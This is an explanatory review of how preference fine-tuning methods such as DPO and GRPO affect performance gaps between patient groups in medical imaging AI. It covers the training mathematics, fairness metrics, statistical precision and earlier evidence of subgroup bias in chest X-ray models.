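# Does Preference Fine-Tuning Widen or Narrow Performance Gaps Between Patient Groups?

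## How preference fine-tuning works in medical AI

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of training an AI model. Developers gather pairs of outputs for the same input, mark the better one in each pair, and adjust the model to make the better output more likely and the worse one less likely. The technique became widespread with chatbots, whose developers had people rank the answers. In medicine, researchers apply it to vision-language models, which take an image such as a chest X-ray, often with a question, and write an answer, a caption or a full radiology report.

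Researchers usually report the result as an average over all test patients. That average can rise because the worst-served patients catch up, but it can also rise while the model gets worse for patients who are rare in the data, such as the very old or people with an uncommon combination of age, sex and race. Which happens may depend on where the pairs come from, who or what ranks them, and how the ranking changes the model.

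### One chest X-ray through the pipeline

Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) documented such a pipeline from end to end in *CheXalign*. They started from CheXagent, an open chest X-ray model with 8 billion parameters, and MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and the radiologists' reports on them. One training image shows a patient with a breathing tube, a feeding tube, a catheter in a large vein and extensive opacities in both lungs.

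CheXagent's developers had pretrained the model in parts. They continued training a general language model, Mistral-7B, on medical text, and trained an image encoder to match chest X-rays with their corresponding text. Then they trained a small network to connect the two, leaving the language model and the encoder unchanged.

Next came supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce reference outputs, such as radiologists' reports, one word fragment at a time. In *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) object that this teaches imitation, because a connecting phrase counts as much as the name of a disease and the model gets no information about why one report is clinically better than another. SFT also does not discourage bad outputs. Hein and colleagues cite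 an experiment in which training on good answers made the bad answers more likely too.

To build preference pairs, Hein and colleagues had CheXagent write four reports for each of 80,000 training examples, with enough randomness that the four differed. Having radiologists rank the reports would have cost too much, so they used an automatic judge. One judge they tried was GREEN, which uses a language model to score each report by comparing it with the radiologist's report, without access to the image. The highest-scoring report became the "chosen" one in the pair, and the lowest-scoring became the "rejected" one. The researchers dropped examples where all four reports tied, which removed 1.6% of them under GREEN.

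For the patient with the breathing tube, the chosen report put the tube's tip 4.9 cm above the point where the windpipe divides, while the radiologist had written 4.0 cm. It also listed the catheter, the opacities and a small collection of fluid beside the left lung. The rejected report described the tube only as stable and added displaced rib fractures that the radiologist had not mentioned. The GREEN scores were 0.38 for the chosen report and 0.17 for the rejected one. A chosen report may still be poor, even though it is better than the alternative, and this one wrongly placed the end of the feeding tube in the oesophagus, when the radiologist had placed it in the stomach.

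The last step is the preference update. Hein and colleagues illustrate its effect with a test image and a newer model, CheXagent-2. Before the update, the model missed small collections of fluid on both sides of the chest and wrongly described most of the lungs as clear. Afterwards, it reported the fluid and no longer called the lungs clear. This is one of three cases that the researchers chose because they were interesting, so it doesn't show how often the update makes such a change.

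### From a ranking to a change in the model

A ranking contains no numbers, and training needs them. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every output has a hidden quality score and that larger differences in score make for more predictable choices:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input (the X-ray and the instruction), $y^+$ is the chosen output, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $r(x,y)$ is the hidden score, or reward. The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the two reports have rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1 and the judge should prefer the first about 73% of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to both rewards would not change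 this probability.

The older route from here trains a second network, the reward model, to estimate $r$. Its parameters, $\phi$, are set to make the observed rankings as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-))$ over all pairs. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model to earn a high reward:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

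Here, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to output $y$ for input $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs from the dataset $D$ and outputs that the model samples for them. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the one produced by SFT. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities are from that copy's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this difference is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it was trained on. Without it, the main model could produce strange outputs that score well, or settle on a handful of high-scoring answers.

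Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the second network. Their method, DPO, rests on a fact about the objective above: for any reward $r$, the best possible model is the starting model with each output's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Turning this around expresses the reward through the model itself, as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on $x$. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same $x$, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the pairs:

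$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-) \sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This example uses the two reports on the patient with the breathing tube and sets $\beta$ to 0.05, the value that worked best for CheXagent in Hein and colleagues' search. The probabilities are invented for illustration. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.69$. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen report from −60 to −56 and lowers that of the rejected report from −62 to −70, the logarithms of their ratios become +4 and −8. The expression inside $\sigma$ is now $0.05 \times (4 + 8) = 0.6$, which gives a probability of 0.65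 and a loss of 0.44.

The pair also now has less influence on the model, because DPO weights each pair by the probability of the wrong order, which in this example has dropped from 0.50 to 0.35. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly have weights above 0.50.

DPO uses only the order of GREEN's scores, so a pair scored 0.38 and 0.17 trains the model in the same way as a pair scored 0.95 and 0.05. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. It would have been the same if both reports had become less likely, with the logarithm falling by 2 for the chosen report and by 14 for the rejected one. Some variants of DPO add a term that raises the probability of the chosen output to guard against it becoming less likely.

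### Rankings and correctness rewards

The other method that matters here is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It keeps the reinforcement learning but drops an additional network that earlier methods needed to estimate how much reward to expect. Instead, the model produces several outputs for the same input, and each output's reward counts only relative to the others:

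$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of outputs, $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, std is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $A_i$ is the advantage. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits the size of each step and applies a drift penalty like the one above. The "group" in the name is this set of outputs, not a group of patients.

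Suppose a model judges four times whether an X-ray shows fluid around the lungs and is right once. With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so the right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. With two right answers out of four, the advantages would be +1 and −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to inputs on which the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question, and with that many, a single right answer would get an advantage of 7.9. If all the answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that input about the right answer.

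In *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026) compared how often a model was right on one attempt with how often at least one of 16 attempts was right. Reinforcement learning mostly raised the first figure, and the second limited how far it could rise. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on medical data raised both. The study compared results across imaging tasks, not patient groups, but one inference is that if a model almost never reads some patients' images correctly, reinforcement learning may not help them much.

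The X-ray example uses a correctness reward, meaning that a program checks the answer against a known label and no judge ranks answers. GRPO can also use a learned reward, and *DeepSeekMath* itself ran it on scores from a reward model. Rewards for radiology reports fall between correctness checks and preference judgments, because a report with a dozen findings is rarely entirely right or wrong. *SDR* (2026) computes a continuous reward from the distance between the findings in the model's report and those in the reference. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards the model for drawing boxes around the right regions of the chest, and makes credit for factual content depend on those boxes. *Beyond Language Optimization* (2026) points out that a single reward for a whole report gives no precise feedback on individual abnormalities.

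Researchers use the same terms for different training methods. *Aligning Medical Vision Language Models at the Capability Boundary* (2026) uses "aligning" for a DPO stage followed by reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues call DPO "post-training", and Jeddi and colleagues use the same term for reinforcement learning with correctness rewards. These methods can introduce different errors for patients. A judge ranking reports for DPO may be less reliable for some patients than for others, while a correctness reward depends on the accuracy of its labels. A narrower performance gap after one kind of "alignment" is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the other.

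### Patient groups and rater groups

The word "fairness" is also ambiguous. Most research on fairness in preference learning is about rater groups, meaning people who share preferences about outputs. Sharma, Mehta and Raina (2025), for example, argue in their survey *RLHF* that most training frameworks build in the norms of a majority culture. One of the remedies they review, CultureSPA, gives each culture its own small component for predicting rewards. On a test of cultural norms, accuracy rose from 64% to 78% overall and from 39% to 56% for the worst-served culture. They describe this as halving the equity gap, but on these figures the gap between the overall score and the worst-served culture's score shrank only from 25 points to 22.

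Patient groups are people who share an attribute such as sex, age band, race or skin tone. Whether a patient has fluid around a lung is a question of fact, whereas two cultures can disagree about the polite way to refuse an invitation without either being mistaken. In the chest X-ray pipeline, a radiologist writes the reference report and a metric does the ranking; the patient is the subject of the report and ranks nothing. A separate reward component for each rater group would not help a patient whose images the model misreads or whose reference report left something out. Results from the cultural literature apply to patients only where the mechanism is the same, for example where pooling the data lets a majority dominate the training signal.

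### How common these methods have become

In 2024 Hein and colleagues wrote that most vision-language models in radiology relied on supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. That has changed quickly. Google used medical images with paired text in the reinforcement learning stage of its open medical model, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists several large collections used for reinforcement learning in the next version, including about 606,000 chest X-rays from a hospital system in India, 283,000 CT studies and 336,000 pathology slides. For the slides, the reward measured how closely the wording of the model's text matched the written diagnosis. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) names five earlier methods for radiology reports alone.

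*Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of DPO in medical AI. The researchers applied nine variants of DPO to two medical models, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. The variants differ mainly in how they produce the rejected side of a preference pair. Some have a language model insert errors into a correct answer, some blur or crop the image, and some do both. For comparison, the researchers also gave each model an extra round of ordinary SFT on the same 10,000 instructions.

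Much of the apparent benefit of DPO disappears when it is compared with extra SFT alone. On questions about medical images, LLaVA-Med's accuracy rose from 38.7% to between 39.0% and 42.0% with the nine DPO variants, and to 41.0% with extra SFT. HuatuoGPT-Vision's accuracy rose from 49.1% to between 49.6% and 53.2% with the variants, and to 51.9% with extra SFT. Results on chest X-ray reports varied more. LLaVA-Med's reports originally covered 15.8% of the clinical statements in the reference, and after DPO they covered between 10.8% and 18.3%, depending on the variant.

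Two experts also read a sample of LLaVA-Med's outputs. With one DPO variant, the share of X-ray reports with severe misreadings of the image fell from 82.5% to 57.5%, while the share with minor ones rose from 15% to 35%. Kim and colleagues then built preference pairs around specific mistakes, for instance by swapping only "right" for "left". Accuracy on the image questions rose to about 45.5%, which suggests the content of the pairs matters more than the choice of DPO variant.

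In Hu and colleagues' experiments, every preference method improved on the SFT model it started from, including MMedPO, which had lowered the coverage of LLaVA-Med's reports in Kim and colleagues' benchmark. The two studies used different models and measures. Hu and colleagues also did not give the SFT model a further round of SFT before comparing it with each method, so some of their gains may come from additional training and not from the preferences.

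Neither study breaks its main results down by patient group. Hein and colleagues list race and sex among the possible sources of bias in their data and their judges, and leave the matter to future work. Yet the formulas give a reason to look. Both the reward-model objective and the DPO loss are averages over the training data. If the pairs are sorted by patient group, the DPO loss becomes

$$L = \sum_g p_g L_g$$

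where $p_g$ is the share of pairs that come from group $g$ and $L_g$ is the average loss within that group. A group that supplies 5% of the pairs has 5% of the weight. Suppose training lowers the loss by 0.10 for everyone else and raises it by 0.50 for this group. The total still falls, by 0.07, and the training counts as a success. The formula does not make such an outcome likely, because what a model learns from common patients may help rare ones too, but it does permit it. The objective is an average over patients, so who gets the improvement?

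## How to tell whether a gap has widened or narrowed

To tell whether a gap has widened or narrowed, researchers need the model's score for each patient group before and after preference fine-tuning. They can choose from many scores and several ways to calculate the gap. These choices can determine whether the gap appears to widen or narrow, even for the same model and patients.

### Measures of a gap

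The simplest case is a model that answers yes or no when asked whether a patient has a finding, such as fluid around the lungs. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the finding for whom the model answers yes. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the finding for whom it answers yes, and specificity is 100% minus that rate.

To compare groups, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, a method for narrowing gaps in radiology reports, subtract the lowest group score from the highest:

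$$\Delta M = \max_g M_g - \min_g M_g$$

"Subgroup gap" usually means the difference between the best and worst group averages, $\max_g M_g - \min_g M_g$, where $M_g$ is the average of a score $M$, such as sensitivity, in patient group $g$. This difference doesn't measure how good the scores are, and it leaves out every group between the two extremes. The worst-group score, $\min_g M_g$, measures how well the model works for the patients it serves worst, but not how far they are behind the best-served group.

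A sensitivity gap alone can mislead, because a model that answers yes for every patient has 100% sensitivity in every group and so shows no gap. Researchers therefore often compare false-positive rates too. Equalized odds means that sensitivity and the false-positive rate are each the same in every group. *FairEnc* (2026), a paper on detecting glaucoma, measures departures from equalized odds by the larger of the gaps in these two rates.

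Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, counts missed disease and false alarms together, so lower accuracy for a group doesn't necessarily mean that a model misses more disease in that group. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a model that looks for enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. It found 60% of the enlarged hearts in Black patients, compared with 47% overall, but it was right on 83% of the images of Black patients, compared with 87% of all images. Its lower accuracy for Black patients came partly from false alarms.

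Predictive parity means that the same share of "yes" answers is correct in every group. That share depends on how common the finding is. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups, 77% of "yes" answers are correct in a group where 30% of patients have the finding, but only 30% are correct where 5% have it. Predictive parity also does not count the findings that the model misses.

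Within-group AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to models that give each patient a numerical score. It is the chance that a random patient with the finding scores higher than a random patient without it from the same group, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is calculated without a cut-off between yes and no, so it doesn't reflect errors that the cut-off causes. If one group's scores were all 0.2 too low, its AUROC would stay the same, but many of its patients with the finding could fall below the cut-off.

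### When the measures disagree

Suppose preference fine-tuning raises sensitivity from 80% to 92% in one group and from 60% to 74% in another group of the same size.

| Measure | Before | After | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in sensitivity | 20 points | 18 points | narrower |
| Ratio of sensitivities | 1.33 | 1.24 | narrower |
| Ratio of missed findings | 2.0 | 3.25 | wider |

For every 100 patients with the finding in each group, the model now misses 12 fewer in the better-served group and 14 fewer in the worse-served group, so the difference narrows. But its misses fell by 60% in the better-served group and only 35% in the worse-served group, and it is now 3.25 times as likely to miss the finding in a patient from the worse-served group.

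The difference is a sensible default because it reflects how many more patients are affected in one group than another, whereas a ratio can be large even when misses are rare in every group. Neither measure is enough on its own, and readers can calculate both if researchers publish each group's score. Measures of different errors can also disagree. On one medical model, *EQPO* (2026), a variant of GRPO meant to narrow gaps, had a smaller sensitivity gap than ordinary GRPO but a larger gap in predictive parity.

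### Levelling down and the equity-scaled score

A gap also narrows if the model gets worse for the better-served group. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 62% in one group and stays at 60% in the other, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 2 and no patient is better off. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) criticise this practice, known as levelling down, because the losses do nothing for the worse-served group. They argue that such losses are especially hard to defend in medicine, where accuracy is valuable in itself. They propose minimum rates instead, for example a sensitivity of at least 75% in every group.

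Levelling down happens in medical imaging. *OxEnsemble* (2025) cites earlier work in which methods for equalising performance lowered it for every group. In Bhosale and colleagues' comparison, one older method for removing bias had a smaller race gap on the GREEN report score than a strong standard model (3.0 points against 8.0), but its overall score was much lower (9.4 against 35.8).

To take overall quality into account, Bhosale and colleagues use an equity-scaled score:

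$$\mathrm{ES} = \frac{M_{\mathrm{all}}}{1 + \Delta M}$$

$M_{\mathrm{all}}$ is the score over all patients. A serious weakness of the formula is that its result depends on the units. On the GREEN score, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B had an overall score of 16.1 and a race gap of 1.88 points, while LLaVA-Rad, a model built for radiology, had 35.8 and 8.02. In percentage points, Qwen2.5-7B gets the higher result, 5.6 against 4.0. In fractions, the gaps are 0.0188 and 0.0802, so both denominators are close to 1 and LLaVA-Rad gets the higher result, 0.33 against 0.16.

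The equity-scaled score doesn't reliably guard against levelling down either. In the example where sensitivity fell from 80% to 62% in one group and stayed at 60% in the other, the score rises from 3.3 to 20.3 if sensitivity is entered in percentage points, and from 0.58 to 0.60 if it is entered as a fraction.

Researchers also calculate the denominator of equity-scaled scores differently. *FairMedFM* (2024) uses the standard deviation across groups, *Fair Distillation* (2024) uses the average distance between each group's score and the overall score, and *FairEnc* uses the sum of those distances, which tends to grow with the number of groups. *EQPO* reports accuracy as a percentage but expresses the standard deviation in the denominator as a fraction. Equity-scaled scores from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, and a rise in one is weak evidence that a gap has narrowed.

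### One gap closes and another opens

Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026) give an example with real patients in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*. They trained an ordinary image classifier to detect pneumonia, then trained a second version designed to treat the sexes more equally. For the second version, they used equal numbers of men and women with and without pneumonia and added a penalty to discourage it from encoding a patient's sex. Neither version involved preference fine-tuning. They tested both on the same 1,000 X-rays, 250 with pneumonia and 250 without from each sex.

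The first version raised false alarms for 73 of the 250 women without pneumonia and 55 of the 250 men without it. The second version raised them for 69 of the women and 63 of the men, so the gap in false-positive rates narrowed from 7.2 percentage points to 2.4. Two-thirds of that narrowing came from additional false alarms for men.

Meanwhile, the number of pneumonia cases that the classifier detected rose from 205 to 215 among men but only from 200 to 201 among women, so the sensitivity gap widened from 2.0 points to 5.6. The AUROC gap, however, narrowed from 0.045 to 0.026 as women's scores improved and men's fell slightly. Haupt and colleagues conclude that the second version is not simply fairer. Which version is better depends on how it is used, since missed cases may matter more in screening, while false alarms can lead to unnecessary scans and antibiotics.

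### Gaps that a perfect use of the data would leave

A model can score unequally across patient groups even when it uses its data well. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible predictor usually has unequal error rates when a disease is more common or more visible in some patient groups than in others.

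Suppose that, in both groups, 80% of patients with suspicious-looking X-rays have a disease and 10% of those with clear-looking X-rays do. The model does best by answering "yes" only for the suspicious ones. If half of group A's X-rays look suspicious but only a tenth of group B's do, sensitivity is 89% in group A and 47% in group B. Yet 80% of the "yes" answers are correct in both groups, so predictive parity holds exactly despite a 42-point gap in sensitivity.

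Pfohl and colleagues suggest weighting the test patients so that the groups become comparable. Giving more weight to group B's suspicious X-rays, until they make up half of the total, would raise its sensitivity to 89% and remove the gap. This works only if researchers know what differs between the groups. If doctors have recorded a disease less reliably in one group, or if some of its patients are missing from the dataset, researchers can't detect the problem from weighted or ordinary scores without making assumptions about how the bias arose.

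The choice of test set can change a gap even when the model stays the same. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, the AUROC for recognising X-rays with no finding was 0.87 for both sexes on the original test set. On a resampled test set, it was still 0.87 for women but 0.89 for men. A test set can also hide a problem if it has the same imbalance as the training data. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, a study of 147 people, tested models trained on data in which disease was more common in one sex. The models' AUROC dropped by up to 0.21 on balanced test sets, and the gap between the sexes in missed diagnoses grew with the imbalance in the training data.

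### The change that matters here

The question about preference fine-tuning is not how large a gap is but how much the preference stage changes it. For two groups, with A the better served at the start, that quantity is

$$D = \big(M_A^{\mathrm{after}} - M_B^{\mathrm{after}}\big) - \big(M_A^{\mathrm{before}} - M_B^{\mathrm{before}}\big)$$

A negative $D$ means the gap has narrowed, unless group B has overtaken group A by enough to open a new gap in the other direction. $D$ also equals group A's improvement minus group B's. In the example where sensitivity rises from 80% to 92% for group A and from 60% to 74% for group B, $D$ is 12 − 14 = −2 points.

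The measurements before and after fine-tuning have to use the same patients, the same instructions and the same rule for turning the model's output into a score. Differences in case mix then matter less, because they are present in both measurements, but they can still affect how the gap changes. In the invented example above, a training stage that taught the model to recognise disease on clear-looking X-rays would help group B more, simply because a larger share of its disease is on those X-rays.

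A before-and-after comparison also mixes the effect of the rankings with the effect of additional training. In Kim and colleagues' benchmark, extra SFT matched much of the benefit of DPO, so additional training can account for a large share of the change. The most informative design would add a third model, given the same amount of extra SFT, and compare its change in the gap with that of the preference-tuned model.

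Researchers have used before-and-after designs for other interventions. For example, *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) compares a classifier's gaps on reconstructed chest X-rays with its gaps on the originals. The gap between the sexes tended to grow slightly, while changes in the gap by race varied widely.

*FairREAD* (2024) scores a model by subtracting the percentage growth of the gap from the percentage gain in performance. When the gap is small, a slight change in it can greatly affect the score. If AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.88 and the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.02, the score is 10% − 100% = −90%. If AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.60 and the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05, the score is −25% + 50% = +25%, even though the model has become much worse for patients.

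### How precise the answer can be

Small groups make all of these numbers uncertain. If a model detects a finding in 74% of 200 patients who have it, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

$$0.74 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{200}} = 0.74 \pm 0.06$$

or 68% to 80%. Many groups are smaller than that. Of 2,000 test reports for which Bhosale and colleagues give group sizes, 77 were for Asian patients and 51 for Hispanic or Latino patients. With 51 positive cases, the interval would be plus or minus 12 points.

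The change in a gap is calculated from four such estimates, one for each group before and after fine-tuning. With 200 positive cases per group and the sensitivities in the table, and assuming the four estimates are independent, the change is −2 points with an interval of plus or minus 11. This result would be compatible with either substantial narrowing or substantial widening.

Researchers can get a narrower interval because the same patients appear in both measurements. The model will detect obvious disease and miss nearly invisible disease both times, so only patients whose result switches contribute to the change. Suppose that in the better-served group the model detects 28 cases it had missed and misses 4 it had detected, and that in the other group these counts are 34 and 6. The sensitivities are the same as in the earlier calculation, but the interval shrinks from plus or minus 11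 points to about 8.

Paired resampling applies this idea to any score. A program draws patients at random, with replacement, from each group, keeping each patient's before and after results together. It computes both gaps and the difference between them, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Even with this method, 200 positive cases per group are far too few to detect a change of 2 points. Reducing the interval from 8 points to 2 would take roughly 3,100 positive cases in each group.

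Haupt and colleagues used paired resampling for their overall scores. Sensitivity was 81.0% in the first version and 83.2% in the second, each with an interval of about ±3 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give the 2.2-point difference an interval of ±4.6 points, while pairing gave about ±2.6. They published no interval for the change in the gap between the sexes. If pairing narrows the interval as much within each sex, the interval for that change would be about twice as wide as the overall one, or ±5 points. The sensitivity gap widened by 3.6 points and the specificity gap narrowed by 4.8, so chance could account for either change.

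With more than two groups, noise usually makes the difference between the highest and lowest scores larger than the true gap. If a model had a true sensitivity of 74% in each of five groups with 200 positive cases each, the best-minus-worst difference would average about 7 points. It is safer to choose the groups in advance and report the change for each one. Resampling patients also does not measure random variation between training runs. A preference stage that researchers run only once may have a different effect on the gap the next time. Haupt and colleagues averaged the predictions of five training runs for each version.

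### Scoring a written report

Radiology reports are harder to score than yes-or-no answers because they can describe the same finding in many ways, and leaving out a finding can be as harmful as inventing one. Bhosale and colleagues therefore score the whole text with several metrics. BLEU counts words and short phrases that match the radiologist's report. CheXpert-F1 checks whether both reports mention the same common conditions. RadGraph-F1 extracts findings, body parts and the relations between them from each report and measures the overlap. GREEN, the judge in Hein and colleagues' pipeline, is based on clinically significant errors.

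The choice of metric can determine whether a gap appears to have widened or narrowed. Compared with LLaVA-Rad, FairLLaVA had a smaller race gap on RadGraph-F1 (3.5 points versus 6.2) and a larger one on GREEN (10.0 versus 8.0).

A metric can score equally good reports differently depending on the patient, which is one reason to be cautious about score gaps. For example, a report that omits one of ten findings and is otherwise right has an F1 score of 0.95, but a report that omits the only finding has an F1 of 0. If older patients had more findings per X-ray, the same number of omissions would lower their scores less. A metric that doesn't use the image also counts a correct finding as an error if the radiologist's report left it out, so a group with less complete reference reports would get lower scores from an equally good model. These are inferences from how the metrics work, and testing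 them would require radiologists to score reports from each patient group alongside the metric.

A metric that is less accurate for some groups is a bigger problem than usual in preference fine-tuning, because the same metric may have ranked the training pairs. If GREEN underrates correct reports for one group, training on its rankings can make the model's reports worse for those patients, while testing with GREEN would show an improvement. Using a separate measure avoids this circularity. Ideally, that measure would be ratings from experts who look at the images without knowing which model wrote the report.

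### Groups that no one recorded

All the measures so far require someone to choose the patient groups, and the recorded attributes may not be the ones that matter. Bissoto and colleagues used an algorithm to look for groups in 223,228 chest X-rays. It sorted the images into 15 clusters using the heart classifier's predictions and a description of each image from CLIP, a general model trained on pictures and captions. The researchers defined the clusters on one part of the data and measured performance on another.

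The gaps between clusters were much larger than those between groups defined by recorded attributes such as sex, age, race, other diseases and the angle of the X-ray. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the clusters, compared with 39% to 60% across the recorded groups. AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.89 across the clusters, compared with 0.82 to 0.88. The clusters corresponded more closely to how the image was taken than to demographics, although the one with a sensitivity of 10% contained many men with a high body mass index. Another contained many patients with pacemakers.

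Part of the difference comes from the method. The clusters depend on the classifier's own predictions, so one of them consists mostly of images for which it answered yes. High sensitivity (98%) and very low specificity (2%) are expected in that cluster. The proportion of patients with enlarged hearts also varied more across the clusters, from 8% to 61%, which affects accuracy.

If researchers judged a preference stage by forming new clusters of this kind after training, they would be comparing different groups of patients. If they kept clusters based on the old model's predictions, the new model's performance in them would probably look less extreme even without any real improvement, because its errors would fall on somewhat different patients. Clusters based only on the images and fixed before the preference stage would avoid both problems.

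## Subgroup gaps in medical imaging models before preference fine-tuning

A medical imaging model can perform worse on some patient groups than on others even before preference fine-tuning. Researchers have measured such gaps in chest X-ray models since at least 2020, but they disagree about the causes. The causes matter because fine-tuning could correct some of them but would probably leave others in place. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers rather than models that write reports.

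### Early evidence from chest X-ray classifiers

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested whether a gap can arise simply because a group has too few training images. They trained classifiers to recognise 14 diseases in ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, and varied the proportion of women in the training data. To isolate its effect, they kept the number of images constant and gave the male and female sets the same number of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data.

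Training on X-rays from only one sex lowered the AUROC for the other. This happened to men as well as women, so the drop can't have come only from women's X-rays being harder to read. When one sex supplied a quarter of the images, average performance for that sex was still significantly lower than with equal numbers. An equal mix worked about as well for each sex as training on that sex alone, so having more images from one sex improved its results only up to a point.

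A year later, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues looked for gaps in classifiers trained on the data as they stood (*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, 2021). They used ChestX-ray14, MIMIC-CXR, Stanford Hospital's CheXpert, and all three combined (707,626 images). Their main measure was the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the classifier labelled "no finding". In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women.

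Group size can explain only part of this. Women made up 48% of the MIMIC-CXR images, far above the 25% at which Larrazabal and colleagues found harm. The smallest groups defined by two attributes were not consistently the worst served. In ChestX-ray14 the pattern reversed, with the highest rates among men and people over 80, although the test set had few patients over 80.

### Objections to the underdiagnosis finding

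Two published responses questioned what these rates measure. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* (2022) raises the problem of bias in the data. In *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raise the problem of confounders, which are other differences between the groups that also affect error rates.

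The concern about data is serious because computer programs labelled most of these images by extracting findings from radiology reports. The researchers then split the images at random, so the test labels have the same flaws as the training labels. Suppose a program wrongly records disease in healthy patients more often in one group. A classifier that correctly answers "no finding" for those patients would then appear to underdiagnose that group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that nobody had tested the labelling programs on separate patient groups, and that the labels may contain doctors' own tendency to miss disease in some patients.

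The researchers argue against noise as the explanation mainly because the two types of error moved in opposite directions. Groups with more false "no finding" answers had fewer false alarms, whereas random errors would have raised both. This is evidence against noise, but using one cut-off for everyone, as the researchers did, also produces this pattern when disease is less common or less visible in one group, as in Pfohl and colleagues' analysis of error rates. The classifier's "no finding" answers were also right more often for women than for men, and for younger patients than for older ones, which the researchers attribute to differences in how common disease was.

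Part of the underdiagnosis gap may therefore reflect where the cut-off falls, not a weaker ability to recognise disease in some groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued that a higher rate of missed disease disadvantages a group whatever the cause. That is a good reason to care about the gap, especially if hospitals use the classifier to decide who sees a doctor first, but developers still need to know what caused the gap to fix it.

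### Gaps in newer models

Foundation models, which developers pretrain on large datasets and then adapt to many tasks, have gaps too. In *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?*, Khan, Afzal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned six of them on CheXpert and tested them on sets with equal disease prevalence in every group. All six had a lower AUROC for women. Models pretrained on medical images did better overall than those pretrained on ordinary photographs, but had larger gaps. The models pretrained on medical images favoured White and Asian patients, while the others favoured Black patients, the smallest of the three groups.

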